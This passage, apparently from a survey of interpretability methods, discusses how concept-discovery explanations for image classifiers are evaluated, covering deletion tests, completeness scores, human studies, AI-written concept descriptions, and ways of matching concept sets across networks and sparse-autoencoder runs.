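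The network clearly needs what these segments contain, but the test measures deletion by the number of concepts, and five concepts may cover much of a photograph. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels deleted. They point out that accuracy would fall most steeply if a single concept covered the whole object, but that such a concept would reveal little more than a heatmap. PCA and a version of MCD with orthogonal subspaces came close to this in their test, with accuracy no longer falling after the first concept. Among the methods that found several relevant concepts, standard MCD did best, ahead of ACE.

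Grobrügge and colleagues used the same kind of plot for HU-MCD, which beat ACE and MCD at deletion. At insertion, HU-MCD beat or roughly matched MCD, while ACE did hardly better than a random order. ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts once for the whole class, whereas HU-MCD and MCD rank them separately for each photograph.

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Both areas are needed to judge a model. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares several concept bottleneck models on PartImageNet. One of them, ARCBM, had a better deletion area than an ordinary bottleneck model (0.010 against 0.062) but a much worse insertion area (0.095 against 0.652). ARCBM probably classified few images correctly to begin with, so deletion had little accuracy to remove.

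### What fills the hole

Whatever replaces a deleted region may itself affect the network's output. Balasubramanian and Feizi's masking experiments showed that grey or black filling lowers accuracy by itself. The problem is worse for insertion, which starts with an image that is all filling, so Vielhaben and colleagues left out the insertion test. For deletion, they used an algorithm that continues the surrounding picture into the hole. The result looks more natural, but Grobrügge and colleagues warn that this method can restore what the test was meant to remove. For example, the algorithm might extend a zebra's stripes across a deleted patch of its skin.

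One check is to repeat the test with different fillings. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) did this for heatmaps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a constant colour, noise and blur. Class scores fell quickly with all three, so the choice of filling can't explain the whole effect.

*CRAFT*'s deletion test removes a concept from the coefficients, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network, so it leaves no hole in the image. However, the rebuilt activations may differ from the originals even before any deletion, and *FACE* found that this could change many predictions.

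*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) deletes concepts in two separate tests, by covering the areas of the image where a concept is active and by zeroing the layer weights most closely linked to it. Zeroing random weights didn't cause the same drop in accuracy. Agreement between the two tests is more convincing than either result alone because they have different weaknesses.

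In a large dictionary shared by all classes, *FaCT* (2025) found a few early-layer concepts that were active for every input. Deleting one of these could harm the network whatever the photograph shows, so *FaCT* repeated its tests without deleting them. Its importance measure still ranked concepts better than the alternatives, including Sobol indices.

Hiding a concept's region may have little effect even if the network uses the concept, because another region may supply the same evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) hid increasingly large areas around birds' tails and checked the model's predictions of tail colour and shape. Larger masks changed more predictions, but even large ones had little effect on the confident predictions. The paper attributes this to the model inferring tail colour from other parts, such as the chest.

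### Controls with the same area

Deleting a large region removes more evidence than deleting a small one and adds more filler pixels. A concept for sky could therefore seem more important than a concept for a beak because it covers more of the photograph. Plotting accuracy against the number of deleted pixels helps, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if any other region of the same size had been deleted.

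*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) measures this in a related field. It takes a classifier that recognises a photograph's composition, such as diagonal or curved, and hides regions that people had marked as evidence. The table gives the average resulting fall in the class's logit.

| Hidden region | Blurred | Filled with the average colour |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 1.02 | 2.03 |
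| Random, same area | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Whole image | 2.31 | 4.08 |

Hiding the marked regions had about five to six times the effect of hiding random regions of the same size, so area alone doesn't explain the difference. Hiding the whole image had the largest effect, but that doesn't show which regions matter. The size of the effects varied by about a factor of two depending on what filled the hidden areas, but their order stayed the same.

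Concept discovery could use the same control. For a concept's mask *M*, let Δ(*M*) be the fall in the class score when *M* is hidden, and let *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R<sub>n</sub>* be copies of *M* moved to random places in the same photograph. The effect beyond what area explains is

$$E(M)=\Delta(M)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(R_i)$$

Suppose hiding the sky lowers the score by 3.0, and hiding random regions of the same size lowers it by 2.8. Hiding the beak lowers the score by 1.0, and hiding random regions of the beak's size lowers it by 0.1. Ordinary deletion ranks the sky first, but hiding the sky lowers the score by 0.2 more than hiding random regions does, compared with 0.9 more for the beak.

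This control works less well for large concepts. If a concept covers more than half of the photograph, any random mask of the same size must also remove part of it. Researchers should report how much the random masks overlap the concept along with the result.

The published tests of ACE, MCD, CRAFT and HU-MCD don't appear to include such a control. Ghorbani and colleagues compared ACE's order with a random and a reversed order, but didn't match areas. HU-MCD's test comes closest. It plots the results for a random order of concepts against the share of deleted pixels, which allows a comparison at equal area for the average photograph, but not for each concept.

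### Completeness

Even if every concept in a set matters, the set may leave out much of what the network uses. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures this by testing how well the network can classify from the concept scores alone.

For each position in an activation map, they measure how closely the activation matches each concept vector and set low values to zero. These scores are *v*(*x*). A small added network, *g*, learns to turn them back into activations, and the rest of the original network, *h*, classifies the result. If Acc is accuracy, *f* is the original network and *a<sub>r</sub>* is the accuracy of random guessing, completeness is

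$$\eta=\frac{\max_g \mathrm{Acc}\big(h(g(v(x)))\big)-a_r}{\mathrm{Acc}\big(f(x)\big)-a_r}$$

Suppose a network recognises 50 kinds of animals with 90% accuracy, and random guessing would give 2%. If predictions from the concept scores alone are 80% accurate, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89.

Completeness can reveal concepts that matter only in combination, which a test of one concept at a time could miss. For example, a network might answer "yes" when an odd number of three concepts are present, with each concept appearing independently in half of the images. Knowing any two of the concepts leaves the answer at 50:50, so completeness is 0. Adding the third determines the answer and raises completeness to 1.

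The completeness score compares overall accuracy, not individual predictions. Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of the images. A complete concept set could therefore fail to explain the network's mistakes, which people often most want to understand.

Yeh and colleagues use ConceptSHAP to divide the credit for completeness among concepts. It applies the Shapley value to completeness, as CONE-SHAP does to class scores. A concept's ConceptSHAP score is the completeness it adds, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added.

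For example, suppose stripes alone give a completeness of 0.6, hooves alone give 0.3, and both together give 0.8. Stripes add 0.6 when they come first and 0.5 when they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The value for hooves is 0.25, and the two add up to 0.8. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the full total, treats interchangeable concepts equally, gives nothing to a concept that never changes completeness, and gives each concept the sum of its separate scores when two completeness measures are added.

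Yeh and colleagues also train their concept vectors to increase completeness, while keeping each vector close to a group of image patches and different from the other vectors. Their concepts were more complete than those from every other method they compared, both on synthetic images and on photographs of 50 kinds of animals. This is unsurprising, since only their method was trained for completeness, and its completeness fell sharply when they removed that goal from training.

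### HU-MCD's completeness

HU-MCD uses a different definition, from Vielhaben and colleagues. If *w* is the vector of final-layer weights for a class, and *w*<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of it that lies outside all the concept subspaces, completeness is

$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If the weights are (2, 1, 1) and the concepts cover the first two dimensions, *w*<sub>⊥</sub> is (0, 0, 1) and completeness is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This calculation requires no additional network training, but it doesn't directly measure accuracy. It also doesn't account for how much the activations vary, so covering a direction with a large weight raises completeness even if the activation along that direction is nearly the same in every photograph.

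Grobrügge and colleagues report that HU-MCD's completeness averaged 0.70 over ten ImageNet classes, ranging from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans. The concepts therefore left out 21% to 35% of the squared length of the weight vectors. Airliners also had the fewest clusters and police vans the most, so the number of dimensions covered may explain some of the difference.

Random subspaces with the same total number of dimensions would be a useful baseline. MCD's subspaces for a class cover about a tenth of all dimensions, so random ones would have a completeness of about 0.10, far below the 0.5 that MCD reached.

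Scores from different networks are hard to compare. With five concepts for "beach wagon", MCD scored 0.89 on one ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on another with newer training. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that the second network has a richer set of features.

Completeness does little to encourage concepts of the right size. A set with one concept per class, each covering an entire object, could score close to 1 without explaining how the network recognises the objects. Leaving out a small, rare pattern may hardly change the score. If a casting classifier is 98% accurate on two equally common classes, and leaving out the pinhole concept lowers accuracy to 96%, completeness by Yeh and colleagues' definition is still 0.96.

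### Intruders and names

ACE's first test with people measured whether the examples of a concept belong together. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't fit. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish good concepts from excellent ones. The test also had only 15 questions of each type.

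In the second test, 30 participants chose between four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, then described their choice in one word. They chose the concept in about 14 of 15 questions. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the descriptions.

Some of the disagreement was about size. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person", and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Large segments are probably easier to name because they are more likely to include a recognisable outline, while a small patch of texture may have no everyday name. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't report results separately for small and large segments, so their test doesn't show how much size mattered.

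In a harder task, Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match the highlighted region in each photograph to one of five concepts from the same class.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

Random guessing would give 20%. ACE scored much lower here than in its own intruder test, probably because concepts from one class are harder to tell apart. Recognising a concept isn't enough. People recognised half of MCD's concepts but often couldn't distinguish them, because many looked alike.

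HU-MCD's advantage may come largely from SAM, which learned to segment images by training on outlines made by people. SAM's regions are easy to recognise, but this doesn't show that the classifier divides the image the same way.

Yeh and colleagues tested human understanding on synthetic images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. For each concept, people looked at the ten closest patches and chose the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from ConceptSHAP's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 from PCA's and 3.0 from ACE's. Only eight people tested each method, but the result shows that a coherent group of examples can still represent the wrong shape.

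### Predicting the network's decisions

People can name a concept without understanding the network, so *CRAFT* includes a more practical test. Participants study photographs with the network's predictions and explanations, then predict its decisions on new photographs. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

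| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first task, people had to discover a bias in the network, and their average accuracy was about 62% without explanations and 94% with CRAFT. This is the best evidence that a concept set can help people understand a network. The gain was much smaller for leaves, where the network's strategy is hard for non-experts to see. The foxes were chosen to represent complicated errors, and no method helped with them. People who used CRAFT or ACE did worse than those without explanations.

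*CRAFT* also tests whether splitting a concept makes it clearer. In an intruder test with five crops, 37 non-experts were right 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with their sub-concepts. Accuracy among 36 machine-learning experts rose from 70% to 75%, which could be chance. When people were asked which group a crop fitted better, they chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence, since examples in a narrower group would usually look more alike.

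### Judging the links between parts and wholes

In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, 32 people judged links between concepts. Benou and Riklin Raviv randomly chose ten global concepts for LG-SAE and ten for the co-occurrence baseline, then paired each with one linked local concept. Participants saw three photographs with the local concept highlighted and said whether the highlighted area was a valid part of the named object.

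They rated LG-SAE's links higher on average, and its ratings varied less between links. However, the instructions also counted the whole object as a valid region, so a "local" concept that highlighted an entire car would pass as a part of "car" even though the link would not identify a part. The questions also used different global concepts for each method, and only ten per method, so some of the difference in ratings could come from which concepts were sampled.

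The second part of the study tested names for local concepts. An existing method, CLIP-Dissect, compares words with whole images, so it may call a licence-plate concept "car". Benou and Riklin Raviv instead compare words with individual patches. For 15 concepts that the two methods named differently, participants preferred the patch-based names.

The patch-based method showed a smaller gain over CLIP-Dissect in a test with known answers, which used the masks of 40 object parts in place of concepts. It named 45% of the parts correctly, compared with 37.5% for CLIP-Dissect. Both methods sometimes named the whole object instead of the part, the patch-based method in 20% of cases and CLIP-Dissect in 27.5%. The people who wrote "person" for a face may have made the same mistake.

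### Descriptions written and scored by AI models

People can't check every concept in a large SAE dictionary, so researchers increasingly use multimodal models, which accept both images and text, to describe concepts from their examples. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) scores these descriptions with a test that Paulo and colleagues (2025) used for language models. GPT-4.1 reads a description and decides which new images it applies to. The score measures how well these answers match the images that activate the concept.

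Suppose a concept is active in 100 images and inactive in another 100. If GPT-4.1 applies the description to 70 of the first group and 20 of the second, precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100, and the F1 score is 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Meissen and colleagues tested this on synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images. Descriptions improved when the model saw more examples. Going from one example to 24 raised the F1 score from 48% to 61% for faces and from 63% to 70% for satellite images.

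A concept's strongest examples were often a poor guide to its meaning. A concept for pale staining in tissue responded most strongly to empty slides. For satellite images, using only the most extreme examples gave an F1 score of 65%, compared with 71% for the best wider selection. Studies with people may have the same problem, because they commonly show only a concept's strongest examples.

Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of images that differed mainly in the concept. These pairs raised the F1 score from 66% to 67% for local features of faces, such as glasses, but lowered it from 70% to 65% for satellite images. Removing glasses from a face is straightforward, but it isn't clear what a picture of open water should look like without the water.

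To check the score itself, they used facial attributes with known names. The correct names scored 88%, and automatically generated ones scored 85–88%. Even correct names fall short of 100% because the concept vectors don't match the attributes perfectly. A low score can therefore reflect a bad concept, a bad description or a mistake by the judge.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that models often describe concepts badly when summarising many images at once. It first has one model describe each masked image, then gives those descriptions to a language model to summarise. This may produce better summaries, but the language model has no access to details that the first model left out.

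Meissen and colleagues' test measures whether a description applies to an image but not where, which is its main weakness for multiscale concepts. If tyres appear in the photographs only when a car is visible, "car" and "tyre" will score equally well for a tyre concept. Testing both close-ups of tyres and cars with their tyres hidden would distinguish the two descriptions.

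## Comparing one concept set with another

Two methods can explain the same network with different concepts, and both sets can do well in tests of how important the concepts are to the network and how well people understand them. Anyone using either set needs to know whether the sets conflict or describe the same patterns in different ways. The same question arises when one method gives different results in two runs, and when researchers compare two networks.

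Comparing the number of concepts in each set doesn't help much, because that number depends partly on the clustering algorithm. For cracked concrete, SPACE returned a single concept in two example runs, whereas ACE always starts with 25 clusters. Only ACE's algorithm fixes the number of clusters in advance.

The number of concepts also affects more careful comparisons. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared networks using between 5 and 20 concepts per class. Using more concepts disproportionately increased the number that one network had and the other seemed to lack.

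### Comparing two concepts

If two concept vectors *u* and *v* come from the same layer of the same network, their cosine similarity measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. The measure is meaningless across networks, because the fifth entry in an activation vector may respond to stripes in one network and to sky in another, even if both have the same architecture. It can also fail within one network, because ACE's vectors describe one layer and ECLAD's describe four stacked layers, so they have different numbers of entries.

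Correlation avoids this problem by comparing how two concepts respond to the same images. If *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the strength of concept *i* in region *x*, *z′<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the strength of concept *j* from the other set, and bars mark averages, the correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_x (z_i(x)-\bar z_i)(z'_j(x)-\bar z'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (z_i(x)-\bar z_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (z'_j(x)-\bar z'_j)^2}}$$

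How strongly two concepts are correlated depends on the size of the regions. Over whole photographs, "tyre" and "car" are strongly correlated because most pictures of cars show tyres. Over small patches, the correlation is weaker because most patches of a car contain no tyre.

A third comparison measures how much two concepts' location masks overlap, using the same intersection over union (IoU) that researchers use to compare concepts with annotations. It works for any method that marks where its concepts appear, but here too, coarse masks lower the score for small patterns. *SEMASIA* (2026) applies the same ratio to images instead of pixels, measuring the overlap between the groups of images nearest to two networks' prototypes.

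### Matching two sets

With any of these measures, researchers can fill a table *S* with the similarity of every concept in one set to every concept in the other. One-to-one matching then looks for the pairing *π* with the highest average similarity:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity without trying every possibility. Suppose concept A has a similarity of 0.9 to X and 0.8 to Y, while B has 0.8 to X and 0.1 to Y. Taking the best pair first links A to X and leaves B with Y, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm links A to Y and B to X, for an average of 0.8. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares language models, uses the simpler best-pair-first method and could therefore underestimate agreement.

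Both methods match every concept in the smaller set, even when no good match exists, so the average similarity needs a chance baseline. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of text, measures this baseline by shuffling each feature's activations across posts and repeating the matching.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another

RSVC, the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, first extracts ten concepts per class from each network in the same way as CRAFT, using 16 crops from each photograph. Both networks then process the same crops.

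Correlating the two sets of coefficients directly would be fast, but it can miss a match between one concept and a sum of others. Suppose four crops show a dog's ear, its snout, grass and sky. One network has a combined concept for ears and snouts, with coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0). The other has separate concepts, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Each separate concept has a correlation of only 0.58 with the combined one, but their sum matches it perfectly.

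RSVC therefore predicts each concept from a weighted sum of the other network's activations. If *A*<sub>1</sub> contains the first network's activations and *Z*<sub>2</sub> the coefficients of the second network's concepts, it finds the weights *W* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_1W-Z_2\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The penalty keeps most weights at zero. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients on new images. RSVC repeats the calculation in the other direction, because the first network may represent everything the second does, but not vice versa.

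Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this with two ResNet-18s trained on bird photographs, some of which had a pink square 20 pixels wide added to them. The square was a clue to one species, the common eider, in the first network's training data, but appeared at random in the second's. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's pink-square concept, which got a similarity score of about zero, but they predicted two other eider concepts well, the bird's black-and-white pattern and the water behind it.

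The researchers then compared four pairs of ordinary networks. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but in three of the pairs, a few important concepts scored low. For "barbell", a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting the weights. Predictions from a small transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people, which suggests that the transformer had no such concept.

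To check that low similarity scores matter, the researchers replaced one concept's real coefficients with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. Lower similarity generally led to larger changes in the network's output for important concepts, but made no difference to the class scores for unimportant ones.

The scores were also higher for models with more similar training. Two copies of a DINO transformer, fine-tuned on birds with different random seeds, had an average similarity of 0.89. DINO and a masked autoencoder, which had different pretraining tasks, scored 0.80.

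RSVC compares one network's concepts with everything in the other network's layer, not with the other network's concept set, so the other network could score highly for a pattern that the discovery method never found in it. Replacing *A*<sub>1</sub> with the first network's coefficients *Z*<sub>1</sub> would compare the two sets directly. RSVC also uses crops of only one size, so it isn't designed to show whether one network represents a pattern at a larger scale than the other.

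### Dictionaries that change between runs

SAE dictionaries can be unstable in language models too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that, in one language model, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred when the random seed changed.

Fel and colleagues measure this stability in vision models with one-to-one matching and cosine similarity, ignoring the sign of each vector. Their Archetypal SAE makes dictionaries more stable by requiring each concept to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

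$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

The rows of *C* are 32,000 typical activations, found with k-means. Each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and *Λ* allows small deviations. If *C* contained only (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the concept (3, 1). Without *Λ*, no weights could produce (−2, 5), which lies outside the data. An ordinary SAE can learn concepts in any direction.

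The table shows results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts trained on DINOv2. Convex NMF is a version of NMF that also builds its concepts from data points.

| Method | Variation explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of coefficients | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Archetypal SAE, with small deviations | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Archetypal SAE was therefore as stable as the older technique and reconstructed activations about as well as TopK. In collages of four objects, its best concept for each object detected that object with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

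However, some of the stability may come from how training starts. In the published code, *W* initially assigns each concept to one row of *C*, and *Λ* is zero. If every run used the same *C*, then every run started with the same dictionary, regardless of the seed. An ordinary SAE typically starts from random vectors. Giving TopK the same starting dictionary in every run would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

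Independent confirmation is also missing. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to include Archetypal SAE in a large comparison in *Beyond SAEs* but couldn't get stable enough results from it in their settings. Their own method, ConSDL, replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input and discourages similar concepts from being active together. The next table shows how closely runs on CLIP agree, with about 12,000 concepts and roughly 128 active per token. The second column shows agreement between the matched vectors, and the third shows agreement between their coefficients across images.

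| Method | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The two measures can disagree. MP-SAE found fairly similar vectors in each run but used them for different images. The low scores for Matryoshka SAEs are a concern for *CFM*, which uses one to build its concept hierarchy. However, *CFM* keeps far fewer concepts active and smooths its patches first.

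Sparsity alone can greatly change stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Stability scores from papers with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

Duplicate concepts can also raise the score. Without its penalty on similar concepts, ConSDL reached a cosine similarity of 0.85 on CLIP. The similarity fell to 0.78 when Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which made up 41% of the dictionary by their loosest definition.

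Agreement between runs is still useful evidence. On synthetic data with known concepts, the methods and settings that produced more consistent vectors also recovered the true vectors better, with a correlation of 0.90. But a method could return the same wrong concepts every time. For concepts learned from labelled examples, *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies a concept's consistency across runs by how well it separates its own examples from those of other concepts. A vector with a consistency of 0.95 and a separation score of 0.4 gets 0.38.

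Two runs can find the same subspace even when their individual vectors match poorly. If one run returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another returns (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), each vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 to its match, yet both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this kind of ambiguity in SAEs, where features that didn't recur individually were concentrated in subspaces that did. This is an argument for comparing whole subspaces, which MCD and HU-MCD already treat as concepts.

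### One dictionary for several networks

Universal sparse autoencoders (USAEs) learn one set of concepts for several networks, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a USAE with 6,144 concepts on three networks: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images and captions), and a ViT trained on ImageNet.

Each network has its own encoder *Ψ<sup>(i)</sup>* and its own concept vectors *D<sup>(i)</sup>*, but all of them share the same list of coefficients. At each training step, the method picks one network *i* at random, encodes its activations *A<sup>(i)</sup>*, and uses the coefficients to rebuild the activations of every network *j*:

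$$\sum_{j}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

Concept 12 in DINOv2 must also help reconstruct the activations of SigLIP and the ViT, which makes it more likely to have the same meaning in all three models.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured how well this worked in two ways. Firing entropy is 1 when a concept is active equally often in every network, and more than 1,000 concepts were at or near this maximum. However, a concept could be active in 100 patches in each network without any of those patches being the same. The co-fire proportion corrects for this. If *F<sub>k</sub><sup>(i)</sup>* is the set of patches where concept *k* is active in network *i*, the proportion is

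$$\frac{|F_k^{(1)}\cap F_k^{(2)}\cap F_k^{(3)}|}{|F_k^{(i)}|}$$

The proportion of a concept's activations in one network that coincided with activations in both of the others was above one half only for about the 100 concepts that contributed most to reconstruction. Overall, it was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. The networks thus share a core of important concepts, but even with a common dictionary, most activations don't coincide across all three.

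The researchers also matched the universal concepts to those from an SAE trained on each network alone. The share of concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.5 was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT, compared with none for random vectors. The researchers suggest that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain much of the difference, since two TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 alone had an average similarity of only 0.54. Matching two separately trained SAEs at the same threshold would provide a baseline for this variation.

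A concept that matches across networks can still differ in size between them. Thasarathan and colleagues generated images that activated the same concept as strongly as possible in each network. For simple patterns such as curves and crosses, the images for DINOv2 showed the pattern at a much larger scale than those for the other networks.

### When one concept matches several

Differences in scale cause a problem for one-to-one matching. Suppose one concept set contains "wheel" and another contains "tyre" and "hub". In a photograph, the wheel covers 1,000 pixels, of which the tyre covers 600 and the hub the other 400. The IoU with the wheel is 0.6 for the tyre and 0.4 for the hub. One-to-one matching pairs the wheel with the tyre and leaves the hub unmatched. If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.7, the two sets appear to have nothing in common.

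Two other ratios reveal the agreement. If *M* is the mask of the larger concept and *P<sub>j</sub>* are the masks of the smaller ones, they are

$$\text{containment}_j=\frac{|P_j\cap M|}{|P_j|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap\bigcup_j P_j|}{|M|}$$

The tyre and the hub each have a containment of 1 in the wheel, and together their coverage of the wheel is also 1. Containment alone doesn't show that parts make up a whole, because a car covering 20,000 pixels also contains the tyre and the hub, but their combined coverage of the car is only 5%.

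Coverage also has a weakness, since a large concept set will probably include some combination that covers almost anything. Researchers should therefore choose the parts using one group of photographs and measure coverage on another. They should also compute coverage separately for each photograph, to distinguish differences in extent from differences in generality. Tyres and hubs together cover the wheel in a single picture, whereas "puppy" and "adult dog" together cover "dog" only across a collection, because a picture of one animal shows only one of them.

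Several published measures address part of this problem. *CFM*'s link score measures a form of containment, but it compares concepts within one dictionary and doesn't measure whether the smaller ones cover the larger one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split feature as roughly the union of several narrower features that barely overlap, which is how the wheel relates to its parts. However, the definition is based on which inputs activate a feature, not where the feature appears in an image.

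*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* comes closer to a full procedure, but for text. It labels some of the links left over from one-to-one matching as splits or merges. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) allows several SAE concepts to match one human label, so a concept for yellow and another for the head can together match "yellow head". However, it compares concepts with annotations rather than with a second concept set.

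*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a combined concept's vector is a weighted sum of its components' vectors, for example whether the vector for "red sphere" is a weighted sum of those for "red" and "sphere". The test could be adapted to parts, but parts such as a tyre and a hub occupy different places, whereas a red sphere is red and spherical in the same place. None of these measures combines containment and coverage of location masks for two discovered concept sets.

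It seems common for a concept to have several counterparts in a larger dictionary. Choi and colleagues counted a concept as having several counterparts if at least two vectors in a dictionary four times as large had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it. This was true of 45–55% of ConSDL's stable concepts across four vision and language models. In one example from CLIP, a concept for golden retrievers corresponded to six concepts in the larger dictionary, including fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Fur, tails and muzzles are parts of a dog and a puppy is a kind of dog, but cosine similarity doesn't distinguish these relationships or show whether the six concepts together account for the original one.
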